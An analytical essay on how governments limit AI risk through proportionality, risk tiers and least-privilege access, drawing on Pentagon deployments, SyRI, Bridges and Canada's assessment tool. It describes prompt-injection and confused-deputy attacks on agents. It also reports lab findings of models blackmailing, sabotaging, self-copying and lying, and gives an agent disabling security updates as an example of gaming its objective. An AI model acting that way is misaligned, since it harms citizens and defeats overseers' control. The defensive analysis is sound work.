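# Proportionality, risk-tiered access and compartmentalisation in government use of AI

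## How governments use AI, and the three principles

Government departments use artificial intelligence (AI) to draft documents, search records, analyse images, look for weaknesses in computer networks and, increasingly, carry out office tasks that take several steps. Most of these uses require access to citizens' files, internal networks or, sometimes, classified material. An AI system can leak, corrupt or delete whatever it can open or change, either through a fault or because somebody deliberately makes it do so.

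Three principles limit the harm. Proportionality means using AI only as far as the task warrants. Risk-tiered access sets what a system may do according to the risk of the use and the system's capability. Compartmentalisation separates the system from data and other assets it does not need. All three are older than AI, but officials and engineers now apply them to software whose behaviour nobody can fully predict from its design.

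### Models, agents and tool calls

An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes from training on large amounts of data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Most of the systems discussed here run on large language models (LLMs), which take in text and produce text in response. On its own, a model only turns input into output, so it can draft a letter but cannot send it.

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that plans steps and acts through software tools without a person directing each step. The fullest official treatment of agents is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC) wrote with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US National Security Agency (NSA), and the national cyber centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. New Zealand's centre,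 NCSC-NZ, dates it 1 May 2026. The paper lists the parts of an agent as the LLM, tools, outside data sources, a memory and a planning routine, and notes that some agents create sub-agents to do parts of the work.

In an invented example, a benefits agency employs 3,000 caseworkers and holds files on 10 million claimants. Each caseworker handles about 200 files. The agency wants an agent that reads incoming letters, retrieves the relevant files and proposes payments.

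The model inside this agent can access the file store only through ordinary software. When a letter arrives, the software puts its text into the model's input, along with the agency's instructions and a list of the available tools, such as "look up a file" or "propose a payment". The model then produces a tool call, a short structured output that names a tool and fills in the details, such as the claimant's number. The software carries out the call and adds the result to the model's input, and the model produces the next call, until the task is done. The tools and permissions that people set up outside the model therefore determine what the agent can do. The natural place for a check is between the call and its execution, because a check there works even when the model's output is wrong.

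This arrangement is vulnerable because instructions and data both reach the model as text. In a prompt injection attack, someone places text where the system will read it as data, and the system treats it as an instruction. A letter to the benefits agency could contain a line telling the agent to fetch other claimants' files and copy their bank details into its reply. The agencies give the example of a phishing email that gets an email-monitoring agent to download malware, and note that an agent with web search can pick up hostile text from any page it opens. They recommend filtering inputs, but say only that such controls "partially mitigate" the risk.

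### The scale of government use

In December 2025 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, opened GenAI.mil, a platform that offers commercial AI models to service members, civilian staff and contractors. Officials said about 80,000 people in the department used generative AI before that. On 1 May 2026 the department announced that over 1.3 million had used the platform, and by 26 June the figure was over 1.6 million, according to its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2026). James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary, said on 22 September that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used it and that about half a million did so nearly every day (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*).

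*GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026), published on 24 September, reported more users in a single week than the 1.7 million Mazol gave for the platform's lifetime. Mazol's number may have been old, since MeriTalk carried the same figure from an announcement of 31 August, or one of the officials may have been counting something other than distinct people. Daily use is even less clear. According to DefenseScoop (2026), the department's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, said in June that 1.5 million people were using AI every day, three times the daily figure Mazol gave later. It seems safe to conclude that more than half the workforce has at least tried the platform, but it is unclear how many depend on it.

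The number of users matters less for security than the data the systems may handle. The department grades its cloud computing environments by Impact Level (IL), and three of the levels matter here:

- IL5 covers controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not classified, and unclassified national security systems.
- IL6 covers classified information up to Secret.
- IL7 is a "semi-official term" for the most highly classified systems, in the words of Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026).

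DoD's *Cloud Service Provider SRG* (2025), a security guide for companies that sell the department cloud services, defines IL5 and IL6 but not IL7. DISA's *Cloud Computing Mission Owner SRG* (2025), the companion volume for the department's own users, leaves missions above Secret to other policies.

Agents on GenAI.mil are authorised to operate at IL5. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks* (2026) reports that personnel built over 103,000 of them in less than five weeks in spring 2026 and ran them in more than 1.1 million sessions. Each session is one use of one agent by one person, so the average was about eleven uses per agent, and many agents were probably hardly used. Some popular agents draft after-action reports and staff estimates for a human to review. By May the department was counting "hundreds of thousands" of agents.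 Building one requires no programming knowledge. The Department of War's *Launch of Agent Designer*, the notice that introduced the tool, promised all 3 million personnel agents that perform multi-step tasks, use various data sources and can be shared between team members. A security office cannot examine this many agents individually before their first use, so most of the control over what they can do comes from the default permissions.

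It is less clear how widely AI is used on classified networks. On 1 May the War Department announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, to deploy their AI at IL6 and IL7. Breaking Defense reported that some of the contracts were still unfinished that day and that the department gave no date for availability. Anthropic's model Claude, however, was already running on classified networks inside Maven, Palantir's military software toolkit. In September Mazol still said the department was going to expand to secret and top secret networks.

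Agents are also moving beyond paperwork. In October 2026 the head of Army Cyber Command, Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, described a "workforce" of agents for running, defending and attacking networks, according to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026). For now, he said, a human checks all of their work, and the command will let agents do more on their own as they prove themselves. (Eubank's term for the technology was "SI", for super intelligence. A presidential order of September 2026 put that term in place of "AI" in official US writing. It covers the same technologies, and The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026) adds that the security and privacy rules stay as they were.)

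### Four sources of harm

The most ordinary source of harm is error. When an LLM doesn't know the answer, it often gives a plausible guess, and nothing in the output shows that it is a guess. In a chain of agents, the next agent may treat the guess as fact. For example, the benefits agent could match a letter to the wrong claimant with the same name, and the proposed payment would look just like a correct one.

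Harm can also come from an authorised user. In one scenario in the joint guidance, an organisation gives an agent broad write access so that it can install security patches on company devices. A malicious insider asks the agent to apply the patch everywhere and clean up the firewall logs, and it does both. The insider is not in the privileged IT group and could not have deleted the logs directly, but the agent's permissions allow the deletion and the system does not check them against the insider's.

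Outside attackers can exploit the same gap. In another of the agencies' scenarios, an organisation gives a procurement agent access to its financial systems, email and contracts "to reduce friction", and checks the permissions only once, at the start. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, and uses it to change contracts and approve payments. Security engineers call this a confused deputy attack, in which a trusted program is tricked into using its permissions for someone who lacks them. The audit logs look legitimate because a trusted identity performed each action.

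The remaining source is a model that acts against its operator's intent without any attacker involved. In the mild form, the model exploits a loophole, as when an agent told to maximise a server's uptime switches off security updates because they force restarts. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) address graver forms in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, a memorandum from Apollo Research and the AI Policy Network. They collect laboratory findings of models that leaked information, attempted blackmail, sabotaged tasks, tried to copy themselves elsewhere or lied about what they had done. They argue that such a model is an insider in the sense US security policy already uses, because the official definition depends on authorised access and on harm done "wittingly or unwittingly". Most insider-threat programmes refer to persons, however, so they may not cover software. Pistillo and colleagues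 concede that models may not behave in deployment as they do in adversarial tests, and they mention only occasional anomalies outside the laboratory. They also cite the May announcement as evidence that models are now deployed at IL6 and IL7, but the department announced agreements to deploy them, which is weaker evidence.

In practice the four causes are hard to tell apart. If the benefits agent sends one claimant's file to another, the cause might be a mix-up of names, a curious caseworker, a malicious instruction in a letter or odd behaviour by the model itself, and the logs may not show which. A safeguard that works whatever the cause is therefore worth more than it would seem from considering any one scenario alone.

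### The three principles

Proportionality has a legal and an administrative form. Legal proportionality requires a measure that limits a right to serve a legitimate aim, be suitable and necessary for that aim, and do no more harm than good. Administrative proportionality means that safeguards should match the risk of the use. Under both, an agency has to justify how much AI it uses, and the justified amount may be none. The cyber agencies advise organisations to consider other remedies for repetitive work, including dropping low-value processes. If half the letters to the benefits agency report a change of address, a web form might handle them better than an AI agent. Limited resources can also be a reason to use less AI. Harper reported that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told the same September conference as Mazol that computing capacity was running short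 and that the department needed to choose models of the right size for their purpose.

Risk-tiered access sorts uses or systems into classes and attaches fixed duties or access limits to each. The Impact Levels are tiers based on the sensitivity of the data, and a system authorised for IL5 needs further authorisation before it may handle secret information. Other schemes grade the use, by what happens to a person if the output is wrong, or the capability of the model. In the benefits agency, summarising a letter might be in a low tier open to every caseworker, while proposing to stop someone's payments would be in a high tier, with stricter review and fewer people allowed to start the process.

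Compartmentalisation means dividing data, systems and authority so that a failure in one part does not open the others. It limits a system's reach, meaning the data, systems and actions available to it, directly or through its connections. It includes two older rules. Least privilege gives a user or program only the permissions its current task requires, and need to know withholds information even from people with clearance unless their task requires it. The cyber agencies' examples of excessive permissions are a calendar bot that can see everybody's meetings and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. Indirect reach is easier to overlook. If agent A fully trusts agent B, an attacker who compromises B has a way into A, regardless of A's own permissions.

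Each principle governs a different decision. Proportionality governs whether an agency uses AI for a task, and how much. Risk-tiered access governs which people and systems may use which capabilities. Both require someone to judge beforehand how risky the use is and how the system will behave. Compartmentalisation limits what the system can reach if that judgement is wrong, but it doesn't prevent mistakes within the system's authorised access. If an agent misreads a letter and a claimant's payment stops as a result, restrictions on access to her file don't help her, because the agent needed the file to do its work.

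### Chance of failure and reach

Expected harm is the chance that a system fails multiplied by the loss when it does, and the system's reach limits how large that loss can be. Suppose the benefits agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of a failure that exposes every file it can open. This figure, like the agency, is hypothetical. If a single agent can open all 10 million files, the expected loss is 10,000 files a year.

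The agency could instead give each caseworker a separate copy of the agent that can open only that caseworker's 200 files and has the same one-in-a-thousand chance of failing. With 3,000 copies, the agency should expect three failures a year and a loss of 600 files. The expected loss is about 17 times smaller because the copies together can open only 600,000 files. The loss from a single failure falls much further, from 10 million files to 200.

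The second gain depends on the copies failing separately, but they might fail together. They run on the same model and code, so one flaw, or one hostile letter sent to every office, could defeat them all and expose all 600,000 files. If the one-in-a-thousand annual chance applies to this shared failure, the average is still 600 files exposed a year, but the agency faces a rare exposure of every file instead of the small leaks it planned for.

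If the agency left the single agent's reach unchanged and made it more reliable instead, on these numbers it would have to reduce the chance of failure to about one in 17,000, and then show that it had done so. Showing it would be harder, because the cyber agencies write that gaps in present evaluation methods make reliable validation of agent security "nearly impossible". By contrast, an administrator can list and cut direct permissions today, even if indirect reach takes more work to trace. Reach also affects the chance of failure. The agencies warn that the information gathered in an agentic system makes it an attractive target, so a system with a wide reach probably also draws more attacks.

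### What the cyber agencies advise

The joint guidance's central advice is that organisations should never give agents "broad or unrestricted access", especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and should use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. This is because an agent's privileges "directly determine" how much risk it can introduce. Until standards and testing methods mature, the agencies want organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to prioritise containment and reversibility over efficiency.

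These are recommendations that no government has to follow. The War Department announced its agreements for classified networks on the day the guidance came out, and the NSA, which is part of the department, helped write that guidance. Agreements to supply models do not by themselves conflict with advice about agents. The IL5 authorisation is harder to reconcile with the guidance, because it covers controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive by definition. One official told Breaking Defense that the authorisation shows the agents meet rigorous security controls and operate within defined boundaries. Andrew Mapes, a senior official in the department's AI office, argued that adversaries are in the same race and that the military cannot take five to ten years over each new tool. His argument concerns how fast to adopt agents and has little bearing on how much each agent should be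 able to access, since a department can adopt agents quickly and still give them narrow permissions.

Read literally, the advice rules out the benefits agency's plan, because claimant files hold health and income details and a wrong payment can leave a household unable to pay rent. The agency could decide the advice is too strict for an office with a backlog of letters, or it could narrow the agent's task until it is low-risk. Either way, it first has to work out which parts of the job need an agent.

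## Proportionality: whether a task needs AI, and how much

When the benefits agency decides which parts of its work need an AI agent, it has to satisfy both the legal and the administrative form of proportionality, and it can satisfy one while breaching the other. A court can enforce the legal form against the agency. The administrative form governs how much testing, review and paperwork a use needs, and UK guidance extends it to the choice of tool.

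### The legal test

In Europe the test rests mainly on Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life, home and correspondence. A public authority may interfere with this right only "in accordance with the law", and only where the interference is "necessary in a democratic society" for an aim on the article's list, such as preventing crime or protecting the country's economic well-being. In the UK, the Human Rights Act 1998 makes it unlawful for public authorities to breach the Convention. British courts divide the question of necessity into four stages, which the UK Supreme Court set out in *Bank Mellat v HM Treasury (No 2)* in 2013:

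1. Legitimate aim: the measure pursues an aim important enough to justify limiting a right.
2. Suitability: the measure has a rational connection to that aim.
3. Necessity: no less intrusive measure would achieve the aim well enough.
4. Fair balance: the gain outweighs the harm to the people whose rights the measure limits.

Suppose the benefits agency wants its agent to read the bank statements of all 10 million claimants to find people with undeclared jobs. Preventing overpayment is a legitimate aim, and reading bank statements could plausibly serve it. The agency would have to explain why it couldn't check only claimants whose tax records already show a wage. Even with a good answer, it would also have to show that the money recovered justifies examining the spending of millions of honest people.

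The interference must also be "in accordance with the law", a separate condition that a proportionate measure can still fail. The interference needs a legal basis that people can find and understand, and that limits officials' discretion.

### The Dutch welfare-fraud system

The Hague District Court (2020) applied a version of this test to SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie, or system risk indication), which let Dutch public bodies link their files on residents to detect fraud in benefits, allowances and taxes. One body replaced the names with codes and linked the files. Software then scored each person's data against a set of risk indicators, which carried more points for rarer circumstances. One published example was a person with several lock-up garages in a neighbourhood who registered several vehicles within a short time. If the score passed a fixed threshold, analysts at the Social Affairs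 and Employment Inspectorate examined the case and decided whether to file a risk report. The report could stay on a register for two years, and the law did not require anyone to tell the person concerned.

A group of civil society organisations challenged the SyRI legislation. They accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim but denied any pressing need for such a severe tool. They argued that officials could ask for more proof when people applied, and that the SyRI projects had been fruitless. The court rejected both points. The State had given undisputed figures of €153 million in social security fraud and €500 million to €1 billion in welfare fraud, and the claimants had not shown that stricter checks on applications would be an adequate substitute. The court also held that the State did not have to prove in advance that SyRI was effective.

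SyRI failed the fair balance test partly because the State kept the risk model secret, on the grounds that people might otherwise change their behaviour to avoid it. The State told the court that SyRI was only a simple decision tree, but the judges could not check this. A person with a risk report against them could hardly contest it, and outsiders could not tell whether the model was linking fraud to low income or an immigrant background. The risk of such bias was harder to dismiss because the State had used SyRI only in districts it regarded as problem areas.

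The other reason was the breadth of the data. The law listed 17 categories, and the court found it "hard to imagine any type of personal data that is not eligible". Each participating body judged whether its own files were necessary for a project, but no independent party reviewed the combined set beforehand. An advisory group reviewed projects, but its advice was not binding and its members came from bodies with an interest in catching fraud. In its public summary, *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*, The Hague District Court called the use of SyRI "insufficiently transparent and verifiable". It ruled that the provisions authorising SyRI's use had no binding effect for the claimants.

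The court did not reject SyRI because of its technology. It accepted, as a working assumption, that the system used no deep learning, and it did not object to risk profiles as such. It distinguished SyRI from earlier cases in which Dutch courts had allowed agencies to exchange a limited set of data under profiles with objective criteria. The court might therefore have allowed a narrower SyRI with a model that outsiders could inspect. The ruling also shows that the suitability stage demands little. If a government need not show beforehand that a system works, the legal test will not reliably stop it from deploying an ineffective one.

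### Facial recognition in South Wales

In *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal reached a different result on proportionality, although the police lost there too. Between May 2017 and April 2019, the force used live facial recognition at public events about 50 times. The software could scan 50 faces a second and compared them with a watchlist of 400 to 800 people. It almost immediately deleted the images of people who didn't match anyone on the list. When it found a match, someone, usually a police officer, reviewed the images before deciding whether to step in. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner from Cardiff, had been near the cameras twice and was not on a watchlist.

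The court held that the use was proportionate, because the benefits were potentially great and the impact on Mr Bridges was minor. It was still unlawful, because the police had no clear guidance on where they could deploy the cameras or whom they could put on a watchlist. Their privacy assessment allowed "other persons where intelligence is required", which the Court of Appeal observed could cover anyone of interest to the police. The force had also written its data protection impact assessment on the mistaken basis that it was not infringing Article 8. Equality law required the force to take reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex, and it had not done so, although there was no clear evidence of such bias.

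Both sides accepted that the more intrusive a measure is, the more precise the law behind it must be. The judges demanded more precision here than for ordinary photographs or CCTV because the technology was new, it captured many people of no interest to the police, the data was legally sensitive, and the processing was automated. At least three of these four features would apply to an AI agent that reads claimants' health details. The benefits agency would be wise to publish a policy stating which files the agent may open and for which kinds of letter. The court accepted that local policies can count as law for this purpose if the authority publishes them.

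The weighing exercise is open to criticism because the judges compared the actual and expected benefits of the whole programme with the impact on a single man. That may be a reasonable way to decide one man's claim, but the cameras may have scanned some 500,000 faces, or about 10,000 at each deployment, and an agency choosing a system affects all of those people. If it counts the benefits across the whole population, it should count the intrusions in the same way.

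### The administrative rule

Memorandum M-25-21 from the White House's Office of Management and Budget, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), told US agencies to keep AI risk management "proportionate to the anticipated risk from its intended use". The memorandum mostly urges agencies to adopt AI faster, and it presents this rule as a way to reduce redundancy and unnecessary burden. Proportionality in this sense is as much a reason to drop safeguards from minor uses as to add them to dangerous ones.

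Before deploying high-impact AI, the category that carries the heaviest duties, an agency must write an impact assessment. The assessment must compare the expected benefit with existing agency processes, summarise the costs, and describe the effects on the public "of using or not using AI". Somebody in the agency who took no part in the development reviews it, and the official who accepts the risk signs it. These rules test usefulness more thoroughly than those SyRI had to meet, but they require a less independent review than the Dutch court wanted. Claimants also cannot rely on the rules in court, because the memorandum creates no rights for the public.

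The definition of AI in M-25-21 excludes systems that only follow rules written by people, but includes systems that learn from data, however simple. The memorandum therefore applies if the benefits agency sorts letters with a small classifier (a program that learns from past examples which category an item belongs to), but not if it sorts them by fixed rules. This gives agencies a reason to prefer simple tools, but it also means that a system like SyRI could fall outside the AI rules entirely if officials wrote its indicators and thresholds by hand.

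British guidance deals more directly with whether to use AI at all. Under the UK Government's (2025) *Artificial Intelligence Playbook*, public servants should use AI only when "relevant, appropriate and proportionate". This follows an instruction to manage environmental impact, so it seems teams should also consider energy use. Teams should start from users' needs and look for problems that only AI can solve, or that AI solves significantly better than existing techniques. Before building anything, they can observe and measure how staff do the work now, to get a baseline for judging the new system.

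None of this rules out the benefits agency's plan. The Playbook's examples of useful applications include machine learning that helps process thousands of handwritten letters a day and generative AI that routes emails to the right team. Whether a particular system is proportionate depends on the alternatives. The UK Government's *Data and AI Ethics Framework*, updated in December 2025, advises teams to consider something else if they can't explain in plain language how AI solves a defined problem. Teams should also decide how well they need to explain individual outputs before they choose a technique, since nobody may be able to explain fully why a large language model produced a given answer. After SyRI, being unable to explain an output is a legal concern as well as a technical one.

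### Passing one test and failing the other

In the facial recognition case, the police's use of the technology passed the legal test of proportionality because the court accepted the balance between benefit and intrusion. It still fell short administratively, because the police had not done the assessment and enquiries that the risk called for.

Conversely, an agency can take great care over a use it should not have chosen. The benefits agency might test its bank-statement reader thoroughly, have a caseworker check every result and offer a quick appeal. Those safeguards might well match the risk of a wrong accusation, but they would not reduce the intrusion on the millions of claimants whose statements the tool reads and who are never accused of anything. SyRI came close to this. Its law provided for coded names, retention limits, confidentiality duties and a human check for false results,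 and the court noted all of these safeguards but found them insufficient.

Minor uses can fail only the administrative test. If the agency requires a six-month review before staff may use AI to correct spelling in its press releases, the review doesn't affect any claimant's rights, but it takes far more effort than the risk justifies. Buying an AI agent to do what a web form could do would fail the same test.

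### The least capable system that does the job

An agency should use the least capable system that does the job, much as the law favours the less intrusive measure. This argument assumes that spare capability adds risk, that it adds little value to the task, and that less capable systems are available.

A scenario from ASD's ACSC and its partner agencies supports the premise about risk. An organisation uses an agent to sort customer support tickets and look up account information. It adds a scheduling component from another company without properly reviewing the component's privileges, and grants broad access at start-up. An attacker compromises the component. Because the agent relies on stored permissions instead of checking each request, the attacker can reach account-management functions and then moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds, although sorting tickets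 required none of this access.

In this hypothetical scenario, the harm comes from permissions and connections. A less intelligent model with the same permissions would have served the attacker just as well. So the premise is strong when applied to a system's tools and weaker when applied to the model's general ability. General ability still matters somewhat. The agencies warn that agents may chain tools in sequences nobody anticipated, and a more able model can presumably find more of them.

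The value of spare capability depends on the task. If every letter belongs to one of a dozen teams, a system that recognises the usual subjects can sort most letters as well as anyone could, and a more intelligent system helps only with the rest. There would be more of these harder letters if many were ambiguous or raised several claims. If a manager justifies a general agent by its usefulness for next year's projects, the agent would meanwhile have abilities that nobody has justified, because the agency has not assessed those projects.

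Less capable systems are available. The UK Government says some older image-recognition systems remain popular because they are simple, need little computing power and have a proven record. The alternative may also involve no AI: ASD's ACSC and its partners, for example, advise dropping low-value processes. If 10,000 people write to the benefits agency every year because it asks them to confirm details it already holds, the agency could stop asking for confirmation.

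However, a simpler tool that is available in principle may still be hard for a busy office to obtain. To train a classifier, the agency needs a large set of past letters that staff have sorted correctly, and somebody has to retrain it when the benefits change. The Playbook acknowledges a shortage of AI talent and notes that training models takes different specialist skills from using ready-made ones. A general agent may therefore be easier to obtain, even though it is more complicated. This is probably where the argument for the simpler tool most often fails in practice.

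The agency should also define "does the job" beforehand by setting the error rate it can tolerate, say 5% of letters going to the wrong team. Without such a limit, somebody can always claim that the job requires the more accurate system.

### Objections to the argument

Weaker models make more errors, and they may also be easier to manipulate with hostile text. A system with an unacceptable error rate doesn't do the job, so proportionality doesn't justify using it. The harm from manipulation depends largely on what the system can do once someone has fooled it. A classifier that can output only the name of a team can at worst misfile a letter, but a small language model with access to payments could do much more damage. Proportionality is therefore not a reason to give the cheapest model powerful tools. It is more sensible to remove unneeded tools first and consider a smaller model afterwards.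 Where a task requires a system to read letters from strangers and act on them, the strongest available model with very narrow permissions may be the safer choice.

There is also a case for using one general model instead of many small ones. An agency with forty models for forty tasks has forty things to update, and its security staff may lose track of them. The joint guidance gives this some support, warning that every component of an agentic system widens the area open to attack. Vought also directs federal agencies to reuse models, code and assessments to avoid duplicate spending. But a flaw in the general model affects all forty tasks, and a small classifier with no network access needs little securing. An agency can keep much of the saving by sharing one model between tasks and giving each task its own copy of the surrounding software, with separate permissions. I don't expect either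 approach to be better in general, because the answer depends on how many systems an agency runs and how much each one can access.

The objection with the most moral weight is that not using AI harms people. A claimant whose letter sits in a backlog may miss a rent payment, and her loss is less visible than an AI system's mistake because nobody investigates a delay. M-25-21 is right to make agencies consider this harm. But it is a reason to reduce the backlog, and a simpler system than an agent may clear most of it. To justify an agent, the agency has to identify the harm that would remain if it used the next-best system. Sometimes a great deal would remain, and the agent would then pass the test.

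### Sorting 100,000 letters

Suppose the benefits agency receives 100,000 letters a year and has three ways to send them to the right team (all figures here are invented). Fixed rules that look for certain words misroute 8% of letters, a small classifier misroutes 4%, and an AI agent misroutes 3%. The agent can also open files and start payments, and in 0.01% of cases it starts a wrong payment.

| System | Misrouted letters a year | Wrong payments a year |
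|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 8,000 | 0 |
| Small classifier | 4,000 | 0 |
| AI agent | 3,000 | 10 |

Moving from the rules to the classifier prevents 4,000 misrouted letters and causes no wrong payments, so it is easy to justify if the cost is reasonable. Moving from the classifier to the agent prevents another 1,000 but causes 10 wrong payments, so the agency would be accepting one wrong payment for every 100 misrouted letters it prevents.

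Whether the agent seems worth using depends on what it is compared with. Compared with the fixed rules, it prevents 5,000 misrouted letters, or 500 for each wrong payment it makes. Suppose the agency considers a wrong payment as bad as 200 misrouted letters. The agent's 10 wrong payments then count as 2,000 letters, which makes it clearly better than the rules but worse than the classifier. An agency whose impact assessment compares the agent only with the existing process, the minimum M-25-21 requires, could approve it without noticing that the classifier is better.

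The agency could also remove the agent's access to files and payments and let it return only the name of a team. The agent would then make no wrong payments, like the classifier, and if its error rate stayed at 3%, it would misroute 1,000 fewer letters a year than the classifier. The agency would only have to weigh that gain against any difference in running costs and in how well staff can explain the results. Here the gain in safety comes entirely from removing the tools, which is a reason to care more about a system's permissions than about the size of its model.

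A web form might help as much as any of these systems. If half the letters are changes of address and all of them move online, 50,000 letters remain, and the fixed rules would misroute 4,000 of them, as many as the classifier would misroute from the full load. The true gain would be smaller, because changes of address are probably easier to sort than the remaining letters, and some claimants who can't use the form will keep writing.

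The agent's rate of wrong payments is also harder to measure than the sorting error rates. A trial in which each system sorts about 5,000 letters would probably reveal the difference between 4% and 3%. In the same trial, the agent would more likely than not make no wrong payments, since the expected number is only 0.5. To be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than one in 10,000, the agency would need to see about 30,000 letters without a wrong payment. Even that result would apply only to ordinary letters, because someone who discovers a wording that triggers payments can send it as often as they like.

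Even if the agency knew all the rates exactly, it would still have to decide how many misrouted letters are as bad as one wrong payment. If a caseworker needs 15 minutes to redirect a letter, the agent saves 250 hours a year compared with the classifier. For each wrong payment, that is 25 hours saved and 100 people spared a delay, against perhaps one household that receives money it must later repay or goes without money it was owed. The agent is the better choice if the agency considers a wrong payment as bad as fewer than 100 misrouted letters, and the classifier is better if the number is higher than 100. An agency that picks the agent has in effect chosen a number of at most 100, whether or not it has written it down.

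## Sorting government uses into risk tiers

If an agency weighs harms for itself, such as how many misrouted letters are as bad as one wrong payment, it can choose weights that suit its plans. Risk tiers limit that freedom because a central authority defines classes of use in advance and attaches fixed duties to each. The agency only has to work out which class its system belongs to. Canada does this with a points score, the United States with a single category of high-impact AI, and the European Union with a list of high-risk uses. In all three, the organisation that wants to use or supply the system normally classifies it.

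### Canada's points score

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers systems that make administrative decisions or help officials make them. These are decisions that affect somebody's legal rights, privileges or interests, such as whether to approve a benefit claim. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, updated in June 2025, about 97 federal institutions must comply. The Canada Revenue Agency, which collects taxes and pays child benefits, is not one of them. The directive applies to hand-written rules as well as AI if they replace or assist an official's judgement, so it would probably cover a system like SyRI, which M-25-21 could miss.

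A summary of client information is in scope if an officer uses it to determine eligibility. A small pilot is also in scope if its output contributes to decisions about real clients. A program that forwards emails based on keywords, or one that only applies an age limit fixed by law, is out of scope.

Departments classify a system by completing a questionnaire when design begins and again before launch, and they publish the final result. The 28 May 2026 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. The risk answers add up to a raw impact score of at most 169 points. Data accounts for up to 55 of these, so a department can lower its score by giving the system less sensitive data or fewer data sources. The system's effects account for up to 52, and the remaining 62 come from the project, the system,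 the algorithm and the type of decision.

The mitigation answers, which cover matters such as consultation, audit trails and privacy, are worth up to 77 points. A department that earns at least 80% of them, which means 62 points, may deduct 15% from its raw score. With 61 points it deducts nothing. The result, as a percentage of 169, determines the level:

| Level | Score | Expected effect | Expert review | Who makes the final decision | Who approves the system |
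|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or none | None | The system may | No special approval |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate | At least one expert | The system may | No special approval |
| III | 51–75% | High | At least one expert | A human | The department's deputy head |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high | At least two experts | A human | The Treasury Board |

From Level II upwards, the department must also tell clients that it uses automation and explain the decision to anyone it refuses a benefit. Staff must complete training courses at Level III, and at Level IV they must take recurring courses and the department must verify their attendance.

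The table's thresholds are current, but its duties predate the amendments of 24 June 2025. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* says the amendments improve transparency, senior accountability, testing and monitoring, so some duties may now be stricter. Higher levels still require more expert review and human involvement.

### How mitigation lowers a level

Suppose the benefits agency's answers give its agent a raw score of 95. That is 56% of 169, which puts the agent at Level III, so a caseworker must make the final decision on each payment. Earning 61 mitigation points would not change the score, but earning 62 would reduce it by 14.25 points to 80.75, or 48%. The agent would then drop to Level II, where it may decide alone.

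The same deduction lowers any system with a raw score between about 87 and 99 from Level III to Level II. This seems hard to defend at the margin, where one more point for consultation or record-keeping can remove the human from the decision. Good audit trails may make errors easier to find and correct, but they don't help a household whose payment has stopped by mistake until the error is fixed. It would be more sensible for mitigation to reduce the paperwork and leave the human decision in place. The 80% threshold is demanding, though, and a department can't earn the deduction with one or two token safeguards.

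Under a less defensible rule, departments that don't know the answer to a question must select the option with the lowest score. In the older assessments described below, some of the data questions were worth four points each. If the answers to three of these were unknown, the agent's raw score would fall from 95 to 83, which is 49% of the maximum, and it would be in Level II without any mitigation. A department can therefore get a lower rating by knowing less about its system. Requiring the highest-scoring option instead would give departments a reason to find out the answer.

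At Level III, the department also has to make the software enforce the requirement for a human decision. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues more generally that institutions deploying agents need a way to apply the directive's conditions to them. In the benefits agency, the software could hold every tool call that proposes a payment until a caseworker approves it.

### Two real assessments from a benefits department

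Employment and Social Development Canada (ESDC), which runs the country's employment insurance, has used the questionnaire for two similar systems. Each sorts requests to recalculate old claims into those likely to raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged. The department can then close the "no change" cases so that its officers can work on the others. It has received about 300,000 of these requests a year since 2013, and over 1.7 million during the pandemic.

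The later system, Machine Learning Workload, received 30 points and a Level I rating in Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*. Eighteen of those points came from questions about data. At Level I, the directive required no expert review, no notice to claimants and no human decision. The department's *How we use advanced analytics, automation and other technologies to improve services* lists the system among those currently in use.

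An earlier set of *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* from the same department gave the first system a lower score (27 points) but a higher level (Level II), because the questionnaire changed between the two assessments. If the percentage thresholds were the same, the maximum score must have risen from less than 108 points to more than 115. Some of the answers can therefore be compared across the two versions, but not the total scores.

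In the earlier form, the department said that the project was in an area of intense public scrutiny or frequent litigation, which added three points. In the later form it said the project was not, though it is hard to see why employment insurance would have become less contentious. With those three points the later system would have scored 33, which might have been enough for Level II. The department also said that the later system connects to other IT systems, but then claimed a mitigation point for having no connections to any other system. In both forms, the department said it had no process to grant, monitor and revoke access to the system. It lost some mitigation points for this answer, but the answer did not raise the risk score.

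The department's main evidence of quality is that the model identifies "no change" cases with 90% accuracy. But according to the earlier form, the chance of a change is only about 10%, so a program that labelled every case "no change" would also be right about 90% of the time. The figure therefore doesn't show whether the model is useful. When the earlier model wrongly closed a claim that deserved a higher rate, the department estimated the median loss at $300 and the average at $900. The later form omits these amounts. Staff spot-check closed claims at random and recalculate a claim if the client asks about it. But a claimant who doesn't know that software closed her case has little reason to ask, and Level I does not require the department to tell her.

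### High-impact AI in the United States

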